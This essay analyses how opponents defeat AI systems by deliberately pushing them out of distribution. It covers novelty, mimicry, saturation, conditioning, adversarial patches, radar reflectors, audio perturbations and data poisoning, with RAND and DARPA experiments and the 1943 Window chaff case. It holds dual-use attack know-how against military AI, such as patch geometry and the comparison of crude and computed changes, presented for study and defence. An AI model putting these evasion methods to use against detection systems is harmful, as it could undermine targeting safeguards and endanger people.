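# Deliberately pushing rival AI systems out of distribution as a strategy of conflict

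## Distribution shift and how an opponent can cause it

An AI system is reliable only in situations like those it was trained on or designed for. Outside them its error rate can climb steeply, often with no sign that anything is wrong. An opponent can therefore defeat the system by changing its inputs. The opponent might field equipment that was not in the system's training data, build dummies that look like the real thing, send hundreds of false targets, or behave the same way for months and then stop. None of these methods requires access to the system's code or calculations about its inner workings. Opponents use such methods in war, competitive games, card fraud, financial trading and attacks on computer networks, wherever one side relies on an automated judgement and the other gains when that judgement is wrong.

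Armies have long deceived people. In *First, Manage Security Threats to Machine Learning*, Waltzman and Szayna (2019) argued that an attacker can now deceive machine learning systems too, without breaking into them, by manipulating what they observe. In an experiment they cite, rotating a revolver within a scene caused a vision system to label it a mousetrap.

### What a trained model learns

To build a program that finds tanks in drone video, engineers collect thousands of images, pay people to mark the tanks, and run a training procedure that adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers match the marks. Because the engineers don't specify what a tank looks like, the finished model relies on whatever in those images went along with a mark. That may be the outline of a turret, but it may also be the hard shadow that a tank casts on sand, or the sand itself. Waltzman and Szayna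 stress that the engineers cannot be sure what the model learned.

To check the model, the engineers hold back some of the images and count how many it gets right. A score of 95% is good evidence about further images from the same source but weak evidence about anything else, because the held-back images have the same desert, camera, season and enemy equipment as the rest. A system's *training distribution* is the range and proportions of situations that it learned from or that its designers had in mind. *Distribution shift* is any difference between that and what the system meets in use. A situation is *out of distribution* if the training distribution did not cover it, either in its appearance or in what that appearance means.

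Project Maven, which the US military began in 2017 to pick out objects in drone video, encountered distribution shift that no opponent had deliberately caused. Katrina Manson, who wrote a history of the project, told The Wire China that algorithms good enough for the desert fell to 30% accuracy or lower in the Philippines, where the background was green and the objects were different. In Ukraine they could not recognise objects in snow or pick out tanks that had lost their turrets, and detection scores dropped to between 10 and 30%. Scores recovered after vendors retrained the algorithms on new satellite images, including images of the Russian column on the road to Kyiv, though Manson adds that this took time. It is hard to tell how much. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's (2026) review of her book, says the Army's 18th Airborne Corps was frequently passing possible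 targets to Ukraine by May 2022, three months into the invasion, but the snow had gone by then anyway. According to Bloomberg figures repeated by The Kyiv Independent, soldiers identified tanks with 84% accuracy and Maven with about 60%, falling to 30% in snow. All these percentages are rough, since the Maven team struggled to decide how to measure accuracy.

A smaller case shows why such failures can go unnoticed. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a news report, describes a test, dated to 2021 by Military Times, of an experimental program for recognising surface-to-surface missiles. The Air Force first gave the program data from a sensor that viewed a single missile at a slant, then data from another sensor that viewed several missiles from almost straight above. Accuracy fell to about 25%, while the program's confidence figure stood at 90%. Major General Daniel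 Simpson called it "confidently wrong". The viewing angle and the number of missiles changed together, so the test cannot show which caused the drop. The program's confidence figure also comes from training, so a shift that makes its answers wrong can make that figure unreliable too.

### Three kinds of shift

Let $x$ stand for what the system observes (an image, a radar return, a card payment) and $y$ for the truth about it (tank or no tank, fraud or no fraud). Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2011), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, found researchers using one name for several things and several names for one thing, and proposed a common set of terms. In outline:

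- *Covariate shift*: the inputs change, but a given input still means what it did. $P(x)$ differs between training and use while $P(y \mid x)$ stays the same.
- *Prior shift*: the proportions change. Tanks become rarer or commoner, so $P(y)$ differs, while tanks as a class look as they always did, so $P(x \mid y)$ stays the same.
- *Concept shift*: the same input comes to mean something else. $P(y \mid x)$ changes while $P(x)$ does not.

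Maven's trouble with snow fits the first description, since a tank under snow is still a tank. The full definitions from Moreno-Torres and colleagues are stricter, allowing covariate shift only where the input causes the truth and prior shift only where the truth causes the input. Being a tank causes an object to look like one, so under their definitions snow changes $P(x \mid y)$ and counts as concept shift. The looser description is more useful for judging an attack because it separates cases where an appearance still indicates the same truth from cases where it no longer does.

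Moreno-Torres and colleagues also mention shifts in which the inputs and their meaning change together. They considered these impossible to solve, and researchers mostly leave them alone, partly for that reason and partly because they are rarer. An opponent has no reason to keep to the solvable kinds. In spam filtering and network intrusion, Moreno-Torres and colleagues note, an adversary working around a classifier can introduce any kind of shift.

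### How much damage a shift can do

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, gave the standard answer for a classifier with two possible outputs. Call the conditions of training the source domain, $S$, and the conditions of use the target domain, $T$. Let $h$ be the classifier, $\mathcal{H}$ the family of classifiers from which training selected it, and $\varepsilon_S(h)$ and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ its error rates in the two domains. Then

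$$\varepsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(D_S, D_T) + \lambda .$$

The middle term measures how far the inputs have shifted. For any pair of classifiers in the family, we can compare how often the two disagree with each other in training conditions with how often they disagree in use. The middle term is the largest difference between those two frequencies over all pairs. It involves no labels, so a defender can estimate it from raw observations. A closely related measure can be estimated by training a second classifier to tell old images from new ones. If it succeeds, the images have shifted.

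The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest combined error, $\varepsilon_S + \varepsilon_T$, that any single classifier in the family can achieve across the two domains. It is a constant because it does not depend on which $h$ the engineers chose. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) describes it as a measure of the mismatch in the link between input and label. It is zero if the true labelling is the same in both domains and the family contains it. When $\lambda$ is large, no classifier in the family works well in both domains, so training on the source alone cannot be expected to give a good result in the target.

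The inequality gives only an upper bound on error in use. If source error is 5%, the middle term is 40% and $\lambda$ is 5%, error in use is at most 50%, but it could be 3%. Repainting a tank, for example, changes every image of it but doesn't affect a model that recognizes tanks by shape. A large divergence therefore makes failure possible but doesn't predict it. The opponent still has to find the changes that cause errors, and the theorem doesn't help with that.

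### Crafted perturbations and data poisoning

Much of the research on fooling AI concerns a different problem. A *crafted perturbation* is a change to an input that an attacker computes against a model, or against a stand-in for it, in order to cause an error. Given one input $x$ with true label $y$, the attacker looks for the small change $\delta$ that does most harm:

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le r} \; \ell\big(h(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

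Here $\ell$ is the loss, a number that is large when the answer is wrong, and $r$ limits the size of the change so that the altered picture still shows the same thing and $y$ stays fixed. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies this as "evasion", in which the altered sample stays similar to the original but the model's prediction changes to one the attacker chose.

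*Deliberate shift* is distribution shift that an opponent causes on purpose. The opponent chooses a whole distribution of situations, $D$, out of the set $\mathcal{A}$ of those it can bring about:

$$\max_{D \in \mathcal{A}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\ell(h(x),y)\big] - c(D)$$

The term $c(D)$ is the money, effort or lost opportunities that the arrangement requires. The change can be large, as long as it is feasible and worth $c(D)$. The truth $y$ can change along with the appearance, as it does when a rubber tank replaces a steel one. Because the quantity is an average, a trick that works three times in ten may be well worth using if $c(D)$ is low enough.

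The two problems also require different knowledge. An opponent needs the model or a decent copy of it to compute $\delta$, but can choose $D$ by guessing what the training data didn't cover. For example, a commander who knows that the enemy gathered its images in summer can wait for winter. Choosing $D$ is less precise, however, because the opponent can rarely calculate the expected loss and has to estimate it or test the trick beforehand, which may reveal it. Only measurement can show which approach does more harm in practice, and researchers at RAND have compared the two.

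Both formulas leave the model $h$ unchanged. *Data poisoning* changes $h$ by tampering with the data from which the system learns. NIST distinguishes poisoning, which happens during training, from evasion, which happens after deployment. *Negative, suppression is VOID* (Strom, 2021), a Marine Corps thesis on how troops might deceive fighting machines, reviews adversarial examples (another name for crafted perturbations) and data poisoning, and tests one against the other. Deliberate shift is neither an adversarial example nor data poisoning, although it is the kind of deception that soldiers already know how to do. Shift can become poisoning when a system retrains on what it observes in the field, because whatever an opponent stages there may end up in the next training set.

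### Novelty, mimicry, saturation and conditioning

*Novelty* means showing the system something unlike what it was trained on. An army that welds scaffolding over its tanks is betting that the training data has no labelled pictures of tanks under scaffolding. This is covariate shift, and it works by increasing the divergence between the training inputs and the new ones. A defender who monitors the inputs therefore has a fair chance of noticing the change.

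*Mimicry* means making one thing look like another. It causes concept shift, because a familiar appearance no longer means what it did. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) summarises the strategists Bell and Whaley's division of all deception into "showing the false" and "hiding the true". Mimicry can do either. For example, a dummy launcher shows the false, and a launcher inside a bread van hides the true. Waltzman and Szayna imagine an enemy tricking a tank brigade's targeting system into mistaking grenade flashes for cannon fire, so that the brigade shoots at its own side two miles away. They based the scenario on a real incident that didn't involve computer vision.

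Data can be out of distribution without looking strange. A very good decoy looks as ordinary as anything in the training set, but it changes the link between what an object looks like and what it is. A small invented example shows how this affects the bound. Suppose that one object in five looks like a tank, that in training every such object was a tank, and that the classifier makes no errors there. The opponent then replaces half the tanks with perfect decoys. The mix of images is unchanged, so the divergence term is zero. Half of the tank-like objects are now decoys, so the classifier is wrong about one object in ten. No other rule based on the same images has a lower combined error on the two domains, so $\lambda$ is 0.1. The bound is $0 + 0 + 0.1$, which equals the classifier's actual error after the switch.

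*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that reducing the divergence between inputs to zero may not be enough, and that estimating $\lambda$ usually requires at least some labelled data from the target domain. On a battlefield, that means somebody has to find out which tanks were real. An alarm for unusual inputs will not go off, and more training on the same kind of image will not help, because there is no visible difference between decoys and tanks to learn. A second sensor may help if the decoy is cold where a tank's engine is warm. Decoys used in practice, such as those in Ukraine, are seldom perfect, so they combine mimicry with some novelty.

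*Saturation* means changing the proportions of different inputs, for example by flooding the system with decoys. It is closest to prior shift. In another invented example, a detector surveys 100 real targets and 1,000 harmless objects. It flags 90 of the targets and 10 of the harmless objects, so 90 of its 100 alerts are right. The opponent then adds 300 decoys, and the detector flags 210 of them. Now only 90 of its 310 alerts, or 29%, are right, even though its score on the old test set hasn't changed.

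| Situation | Alerts | Real targets among them | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original mix | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| 300 ordinary harmless objects added | 103 | 90 | 87% |
| 300 decoys added | 310 | 90 | 29% |

The middle row shows pure prior shift, where the only change is more harmless objects of the usual sort. This barely matters because the detector flags them at the usual rate of 1%. The opponent would need about 21,000 of these objects to push the share down to 29%. Three hundred decoys have the same effect because the detector flags 70% of them, which makes this saturation partly mimicry. The distinction affects the remedy because engineers' well-developed methods for adjusting a classifier when only the proportions have changed assume that each class still looks as it did.

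The harm comes later, when the defender acts on the alerts. If no missile misses, a defender with 100 missiles who fires one at each alert could at first hit 90 real targets. After the decoys arrive, the same 100 missiles would hit about 29 if the defender has no way of choosing among the alerts.

*Conditioning* means behaving regularly until the other side relies on the pattern, then breaking it. For example, aircraft might fly towards a border every Tuesday and turn back, until one Tuesday they keep going. This is concept shift at a time the opponent chooses. Until then, the rule that an approach is only an exercise holds, so a system that follows it makes no mistakes and its past accuracy gives no warning of the change. If the system learns from recent events, the opponent has in effect written part of its training data, which is close to poisoning, although every record is genuine.

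All four methods lose their effect as the target adapts. *Adaptation time* is the time from a trick's first use until the target has noticed it, corrected for it and deployed the correction. Maven's operators noticed the snow quickly, and most of the delay came from collecting images and retraining. Sometimes the target notices a trick but never corrects for it.

### Scenario Zero: an agent that did not notice

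The examples so far concern classifiers, which label things. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, 2023) considers an agent that makes decisions. The team, mostly from a US Navy research centre, wrote it for SAIL-ON, a programme on AI that can cope with the unexpected, run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. In their simulated Scenario Zero, an AI agent flies a fighter jet that has to destroy an ammunition store while evading nearby surface-to-air missiles. The agent succeeds as long as the missiles' range stays constant. When the range increases, the missiles shoot the jet down before it reaches the store. The agent does not detect the change, and it sends more aircraft on the same mission and loses them.

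A launcher can look the same even when its missiles fly further. The agent can identify every object correctly and still fail, because a route that used to be safe now ends in a loss. Unlike a classifier's mistake, this one also compounds. Each lost aircraft was evidence that the old range was wrong, but the agent could not use it.

Chadwick and colleagues offer the scenario as an illustration, with no count of trials, so it shows how such a failure would go and leaves open how often it would happen. They do set out how to test for it. The range would go to 50, 55 or 60 km for an easy, medium or hard version. An agent scores 1 for destroying the store without losses, 0.5 for giving up the mission without losses, and 0 if it loses aircraft or runs out of time. Recognising that something is wrong and turning back therefore earns half marks. Not every difference deserves a reaction, either: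 a missile that flies 51 km when the agent's model of the world has a maximum of 50 is a "nuisance novelty", new in the literal sense and probably harmless. (The programme's "novelty" is wider than the sense defined earlier. One of its examples is a missile site that turns out to be a decoy, which is mimicry.)

Later work has measured how well agents detect and adjust to changes, mostly in board games. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (2025) describes the SAIL-ON procedure. An outside team supplies an agent, and the evaluators enter it in a tournament that begins under the normal rules. At a point not disclosed to the team, the evaluators introduce one of 45 to 50 secret changes. They compare the share of games the agent wins before and after the change, and record whether and how soon it signals that it has detected one. This is close to a laboratory measure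 of adaptation time. *Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments* (Thai, Soni and colleagues, 2023) reports high rates of detection and adjustment in similar third-party tests on Monopoly, when either the rules or the agent's own possible actions changed. Several of the Scenario Zero researchers have since studied planning agents in a more realistic simulation, in *Novelty Accommodating Multi-Agent Planning in High Fidelity Simulated Open World* (Chao, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2023).

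An agent can therefore learn to notice that its world has changed, at least in Monopoly. Those results are less informative about changes made by an enemy, because the evaluators drew theirs from a general library. An opponent would pick the change that hurts this agent most and might pick another once the agent had adjusted. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) acknowledges that its framework does not adequately model changes in the behaviour of other agents, which it counts among the most common sources of novelty.

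Researchers have begun to use tailored changes to test AI agents that work through a computer's command line. The method in *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) starts from a description of how agents solved a task. It then prompts a language model to propose small changes to the environment that keep the goal the same but require a different solution. The agent gets no warning of these changes. This closely resembles the maximisation that defines deliberate shift, with a preference for small changes replacing the cost term. An opponent who could watch an agent at work could automate the search for its weak points in much the same way.

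## Crafted patterns against crude changes: RAND's experiments

Researchers published thousands of papers on crafted perturbations between 2013 and 2020, but few asked whether a real opponent would bother to use one. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) was an early exception. It criticised the rules shared by well over fifty papers on defences, in which an attacker receives an ordinary input and may change it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system where the attacker would need the change to be undetectable, and found no compelling example. They pointed out that an attacker who wants self-driving cars to crash could knock over a stop sign rather than subtly alter it, as in a popular scenario. Knocking it over requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Illegal streamers of pay-per-view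 boxing already evade automated filters with obvious changes, such as cropping the picture or refilming a screen, because their viewers don't mind.

*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), from the US research organisation RAND, examines whether such attacks are practical against military systems. In its scenario, US forces use cameras, imaging radar and intercepted communications to look for a valuable enemy asset. AI models process each source, another program combines the detections, and people check whatever it flags. The enemy wants the system to miss the asset.

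Zhang and colleagues assumed that the enemy has to alter physical objects or its own transmissions. An enemy who had broken into the American network could do more damage in other ways than by altering pixels. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) similarly describes ordinary cyber attacks on AI systems as often more practical than mathematical ones for an attacker who has access. Zhang and colleagues tested printed patterns against cameras and metal reflectors against radar, but only their audio experiment compared computed and crude changes directly. They left decoys for later work, so their results concern hiding and don't establish how well saturation works.

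### Printed patterns and cameras

The team first tested attacks digitally, on a simple network that sorted small pictures into ten kinds with 73% accuracy. The attacker could change every pixel. An attacker with an exact copy of the network cut accuracy to 8%. One with neither the training data nor the design had to build a stand-in, and still cut it to 18%. Secrecy therefore gave little protection, although the pictures were so uniform that the stand-in may have been unusually close to the original.

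The team then used a drone to film a Jeep, with and without printed patches, at a desert property in California. They shot 22 video sequences, mostly from 400 feet, and ran them through versions of a well-known object detector. They made each patch by adjusting its colours to maximise the detector's error while randomly rotating, resizing and brightening it, so that the pattern would not depend on a single view. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives the technical details.

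When the team pasted the patches into images digitally, detection fell almost to zero. The printed patches had much less effect. At a height of about 100 feet, they could make the detector identify the Jeep as two objects, but any higher and the camera could not resolve the pattern, so the effect disappeared. Hartnett and colleagues call the physical attacks "entirely ineffective", but warn that some of their evaluation was qualitative and that they did not explore the possible settings systematically. The detectors were also poorly suited to the site. None had a category for Jeeps, and one often labelled the Jeep a building. The patches were also affected by distribution shift, since the team had computed them on other images.

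The height limit follows from simple geometry. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, express it as

$$\rho = \frac{Rg}{s},$$

where the patch has $R$ cells along a side of $s$ metres and each image pixel covers $g$ metres of ground. The result, $\rho$, is the number of cells that fall within the width of one pixel. For a two-metre patch with 256 cells on a side and pixels covering 5.6 cm, it is about seven, so each pixel blends roughly fifty cells. Doubling the height doubles $g$ and blurs the pattern further. In simulation, their patch succeeded against 69% of vehicles from 19–30 metres, 18% from 30–40 metres and under 4% from 50–63 metres. RAND's 100 feet is about 30 metres.

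Shrestha and colleagues also measured how much less often a patch succeeds when the attacker doesn't know the exact view. Against a model that labels every pixel, patches computed separately for each image succeeded on all 24 images tested, while a single printable patch that had to work for every vehicle, height and position succeeded on 42% of them. Against ordinary object detectors, the computed pattern raised the success rate by at most 2.6 percentage points over a plain decal of the same size. A test with printed decals on model cars found no effect, but it was too small to rule one out.

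*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) reports stronger effects at greater heights. Printed sheets on car roofs cut a detector's confidence to between 20 and 34% of its usual level from about 40 metres, and to between 21 and 75% from a drone at 60 metres. These results suggest that 100 feet is not a general limit, although the detector was old and the attacker had complete knowledge of it. The paper credits the physical results to a 2022 study by Du and colleagues.

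Woo and Lee's digital tests compared random and computed patterns, which the Jeep experiment did not. A random pattern on the roof cut the detector's average precision, a combined score for finding and labelling objects, from 56% to 20%. A computed pattern cut it to 6%. Most of the drop in precision therefore came from covering the roof at all, but the computed pattern reduced the detector's confidence much more, by 73% compared with 29% for the random one.

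Other recent attacks succeeded at shorter distances or on scale models. The patches in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) worked best at 1 to 1.5 metres. Simulated camouflage in *ComplicitSplat* (2025) degraded detection at every height tested, but the highest was 30 metres. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports complete success with camouflage covering whole vehicles, but the test was very small and used images projected onto 3D-printed scenes.

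Military aircraft may watch from much further away than the drone Zhang and colleagues used. For an aircraft at 25,000 feet, 250 km from its target, they estimate that a patch would have to be at least the size of a football field. They add that, at 30 frames a second, a patch that worked in 99% of video frames would still let the detector find a moving vehicle every 3.3 seconds. That calculation treats errors in different frames as independent, but neighbouring frames look nearly the same. A patch that works in one will probably work in the next, so the gaps between detections could be much longer.

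### Reflectors and radar

Imaging radar builds a picture from reflected pulses. A corner reflector, made of three metal surfaces at right angles, sends the pulses straight back and appears as a bright spot. A reflector one foot wide can return as strong a signal as an object with a radar cross-section of 500 square metres.

Zhang and colleagues trained a detector to find and identify ten types of military vehicle, then added simulated reflectors to the test images. Average precision fell from 57% to 32% when the reflectors sat on the vehicles, but stayed at 57% when they were scattered at random. This is novelty in the sense defined earlier, because the detector had no training examples of vehicles under reflectors. After the team retrained it with such examples, precision recovered to 56%.

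Retraining was easy here because the team had placed the reflectors and knew which vehicle was under each one. An army would have to find this out first, just as Maven's vendors had to collect new images after the snow. A large enough reflector might also hide a vehicle completely, leaving a retrained model nothing to recognise. The team expected this but did not test it. But using reflectors is risky for the enemy too, because simple software can find the bright spots they make, and the defender may send a camera to look at them.

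### Computed noise and plain static

For the intercepted communications, the team used a program that identifies which of a known set of people is speaking. They tested it on Mandarin recordings of 100 speakers. The computed change was the Carlini-Wagner attack, which adds noise too faint to notice and makes transcription software produce words the attacker chooses. In one trial, software transcribed "we plan on retreating" as "continue forward". The crude changes were added static, lower volume and a lower sampling rate (fewer measurements of the sound per second).

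| Change to the recording | Speakers identified correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Computed noise | 70% |
| Plain static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

Cutting the sampling rate by just 10% did significant damage, although listeners could not hear the difference.

The comparison is unfair to the computed noise. Carlini and Wagner designed their method to fool transcription software, where the RAND team found that it could succeed every time, but the team tested it on speaker identification. The computed noise was also much fainter than the static. If an attacker computed the most harmful noise against the right model and could make it as loud as the static, it would do at least as much harm, because plain static is one of the options in that search. The experiment therefore shows that crude changes can do better when the attacker has the wrong model and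 has to keep the computed noise faint, not that they are inherently stronger.

Computed patterns face these handicaps in practice too, because they exploit fine details of how one model works, and a different model, a blurred image or a noisy radio link can spoil them. Lowering the sampling rate removes information the model learned to use, so the attacker doesn't need to know the model's parameters or preserve a delicate pattern. When the team sent recordings through a real radio, static stopped the transcription software from working on both altered and unaltered clips. But computed attacks on audio were improving. Zhang and colleagues cite FAKEBOB, a method that needs only the target's outputs in response to queries and succeeded 70–100% of the time when played through the air, typically in quiet rooms with the loudspeaker beside the microphone.

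Crude changes are easier to notice because they alter the whole recording. When the team summarised each clip by its main statistical features, those with static, lower volume and lower sampling rates formed separate groups. Clips with computed noise were much harder to distinguish. A defender can also prepare for a lower sampling rate by training on many rates or by reducing every recording to the lowest one.

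Retraining may give less lasting protection against computed patterns than against crude changes. Zhang and colleagues think protecting a model against a known pattern is often trivial. But an attacker who knows the updated model can compute another, whereas an opponent using crude changes has to think of a new trick. Gilmer and colleagues explain the difference by who moves first. The defender can collect examples and train on them if the attacker's method does not depend on the defender's model, but if it does, every update changes the examples the attacker will produce.

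### Noticing, correcting and fielding

Zhang and colleagues drew their account of this contest from the radio and radar war of 1939–1945 and from the US strategist John Boyd's cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The side that adapts faster gains an advantage. In the terms used here, adaptation time is

$$T = t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{correct}} + t_{\text{field}} .$$

The RAND team estimates that $t_{\text{correct}}$, the time to develop a software patch, countermeasure or new tactic, is days to weeks. Fielding takes hours for a software update but weeks if people need training. They give no figure for how long noticing the problem takes, which depends on luck, how often staff check the system's output and whether statistical alarms go off. All these times are estimates, because the team did not time anyone going through the cycle.

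A successful hiding trick is hard to notice because it produces no alert. Decoys produce false alerts that people investigate, and each decoy they expose becomes a labelled example for retraining. Other things being equal, $t_{\text{notice}}$ should therefore be longer for hiding than for decoys.

Adaptation time $T$ also determines how much a trick is worth. A trick that brings a benefit $b$ each day it works is worth using only if $bT$ exceeds its cost. Zhang and colleagues doubt that an enemy would keep repainting a pattern the size of a football field if the defender could spot each new one within a few days.

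### Combining sensors

Zhang and colleagues recommend *sensor fusion*, which combines the evidence from different sensors so that an enemy has to deceive several at once. A printed patch, for example, does not affect radar. Their evidence is a fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when an experimental Uber car struck a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. They did not build or attack a sensor-fusion system.

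The car had a camera, radar and a laser range-finder, and two of the three failed to detect the pedestrian correctly, so a majority vote would have failed too. In the last 5.6 seconds the software changed its classification of her at least six times. Each time it discarded the record of her movement, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping a continuous record of each object and matching every new detection to it, whatever label the sensors currently give. An unfamiliar situation can still make several sensors fail at once, as it did in Tempe.

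DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is now funding tests on complete systems. Its *SABER* programme page describes the security risks of AI on the battlefield as "largely unknown", because researchers have tested attacks mostly under controlled conditions. SABER is assembling a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to attack self-driving ground vehicles and then drones. Programme manager Nathaniel Bastian told SIGNAL Media, in *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, that earlier work had concentrated too much on the model, when an enemy could also manipulate the environment or the sensors.

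The plans address several gaps in the RAND study. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the red team must consider effects on several sensors, and the exercises will vary how much the team knows about the target and how stealthy its attacks are. In May 2026 the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and join field tests. Participants in the exercises need a Secret clearance, and DARPA must approve anything they publish, which may be why no results seem to have appeared.

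## Keeping a surprise in reserve: aluminium strips against radar in 1943

On the night of 24–25 July 1943, British bombers flying to Hamburg dropped millions of strips of metal foil, code-named Window, and German radar operators saw thousands of aircraft that did not exist. Britain and Germany had both known of the trick for at least a year but had held it back. The episode is part of the radar war that Zhang and colleagues drew on, and historians can follow the trick's effect almost raid by raid.

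The designers and operators of the German defences had planned for a modest number of radar echoes, each from an aircraft. No machine in the defences learned from data, but these expected conditions were the system's training distribution in the wider sense used here. The strips took the system outside that distribution within minutes.

### What the night fighters relied on

*To What Extent Did Royal Air Force Employment of Electronic Warfare Contribute*, an essay by the RAF officer O'Dell, describes the German system, Himmelbett ("four-poster bed"), as a series of boxes about 20 miles wide. A long-range radar called Freya gave the first warning. Inside each box, one Würzburg, a more precise radar with a shorter range, measured the bomber's height and position, while a second tracked a German fighter. Staff projected both positions onto a table map, and a controller used the map to talk the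 fighter pilot to within sight of the bomber. From February 1942 the fighters also began to carry their own small radar, the Lichtenstein, for the last part of the chase. Other Würzburgs aimed searchlights and anti-aircraft guns.

Each box could deal with only a few bombers at a time. Before the RAF had permission to use foil, it exploited this limit by saturating the radar with real bombers, which was expensive. On 30 May 1942 it sent three waves over Cologne within 150 minutes, whereas earlier raids had taken more than seven hours. The first wave lost 4.8% of its aircraft, the second 4.1% and the third 1.9%.

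### Ninety-two million strips

A radar sends out pulses of radio waves and picks up their reflections. When a pulse meets a metal strip half as long as the radar's wavelength, it drives a current back and forth along the strip, and the strip returns a much stronger echo than an object that small normally would. The Würzburg's wavelength was 53.5 cm, so the British cut their strips to about 27 cm. The Lichtenstein worked at 61 cm, close enough for the same strips to disturb it too.

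For $N$ strips tumbling at random, a common approximation for the total reflecting area is

$$\sigma \approx 0.15\,N\lambda^2,$$

where $\lambda$ is the wavelength. At 53.5 cm, a thousand strips have a reflecting area of about 43 square metres, which is in the range of a large aircraft. The strips were light, so they stopped moving forward almost at once and then sank slowly, and the false echo lasted long after the bomber had gone. Modern radars can use this against them by measuring the speed of whatever returns the pulse and ignoring objects that hardly move.

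O'Dell writes that 746 bombers dropped 92 million strips over Hamburg, producing echoes like those of 11,000 aircraft, about fifteen for every real one. "The enemy are reproducing themselves", one German controller reported. Fighter crews chased targets that were not there, and searchlights swung aimlessly. The trick combined saturation with mimicry. It worked because operators could not tell a cloud of foil from a bomber, and numbers alone would not have been enough, as with the 300 decoys in the earlier invented example.

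The RAF lost 1.5% of its bombers that night. O'Dell compares this with 7.2% in a raid on Hamburg in similar weather a year earlier, but a single costly night is a poor baseline. *The Bomber War*, part of the official history of Canada's air force, gives an average loss rate of 5% for major raids in April 1943. In June, loss rates for the six bomber groups it lists ranged from 3.8% to 7.1%. Against a baseline of 5%, Window reduced losses on the first night by about 70%.

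Three more raids on Hamburg followed within ten days, with losses of 2.2%, 3.6% and 4.1%. If each of the four raids involved about 750 aircraft and would otherwise have lost 5% of them, Window saved roughly 65 bombers. The raids killed around 40,000 people in the city.

### How the defenders recovered

German scientists recognised the strips immediately because they had tested their own, so the delay came from correcting for the strips' effect on radar.

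The Germans' quickest correction was to stop guiding each fighter to a particular bomber. The foil hid individual aircraft but showed where the whole stream was going, so ground stations began to broadcast a running commentary on its position. Pilots flew into the stream and looked for bombers by eye. Over the target itself, single-engined fighters attacked bombers that showed up against the searchlights and fires, a method called Wilde Sau ("Wild Boar"). Its chief advocate, the former bomber pilot Hajo Herrmann, had been testing it during the spring raids on the Ruhr, so the Germans already had a half-developed alternative when Himmelbett failed. Pilots without instruments for blind flying had to land in the dark, and many crashed.

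A second method, Zahme Sau ("Tame Boar"), sent twin-engined night fighters into the bomber stream along its whole route. The Germans first used it in strength against a raid on the rocket test site at Peenemünde on 17–18 August, 24 days after the RAF first used Window. The RAF lost 7% of the bombers it sent.

*Into the Electronic Age, Hamburg and After*, from the same Canadian history, quotes a German radar operator whose crew shot down two bombers over Berlin that month. "Radar had nothing to do with our success that night", he said. Berlin allows a fairer comparison than Hamburg or Peenemünde, because the RAF had also bombed it shortly before it began using Window.

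| Raid on Berlin | Share of bombers lost |
|---|---|
| 27–28 March 1943, before Window | about 2% |
| 29–30 March 1943, before Window | 6.4% |
| 31 August 1943, with Window | 7.6% |
| 3–4 September 1943, with Window | 6.3% |

Weather, routes and aircraft types varied between these raids, but five weeks after Hamburg the defences of Berlin were at least as deadly as in the spring. The foil must still have given some protection, because the bombers that strayed outside the cloud suffered most on the August raids. The Germans had recovered mainly by relying less on the equipment that Window disrupted.

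Repairing that equipment took much longer. A new fighter radar, the SN-2, used frequencies that the existing strips did not affect, and most night fighters carried it by early 1944, about six months after Hamburg. The Royal Air Force Historical Society's *Journal 28* (2003) lists two modifications, Würzlaus and Nuremberg, that were supposed to help the gun-aiming radars distinguish aircraft from foil, but they seem to have helped only partly. On 24–25 March 1944, strong winds scattered both the foil and the bombers. The RAF lost 72 aircraft, and O'Dell attributes 50 of those losses to radar-guided guns, although on most nights in that period fighters did far more damage than guns.

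Different parts of a defence can therefore take different amounts of time to adapt to the same trick. New tactics took weeks, the new fighter radar took months, and the guns still had trouble after eight months.

The corrections also gave the RAF new ways to interfere. German pilots now depended on the running commentary, so British aircraft drowned it out with engine noise, and German speakers in England broadcast false orders. At one point the Germans directed their fighters through a forces' radio station, playing waltzes to mean Munich and jazz to mean Berlin, until the British jammed that too. But the Germans had also learned to follow the bombers' own radar transmissions. In January 1944 the RAF lost an average of 6.3% of its bombers over Germany, a higher rate than in the spring of 1943, before Window was introduced.

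### Why both sides had waited

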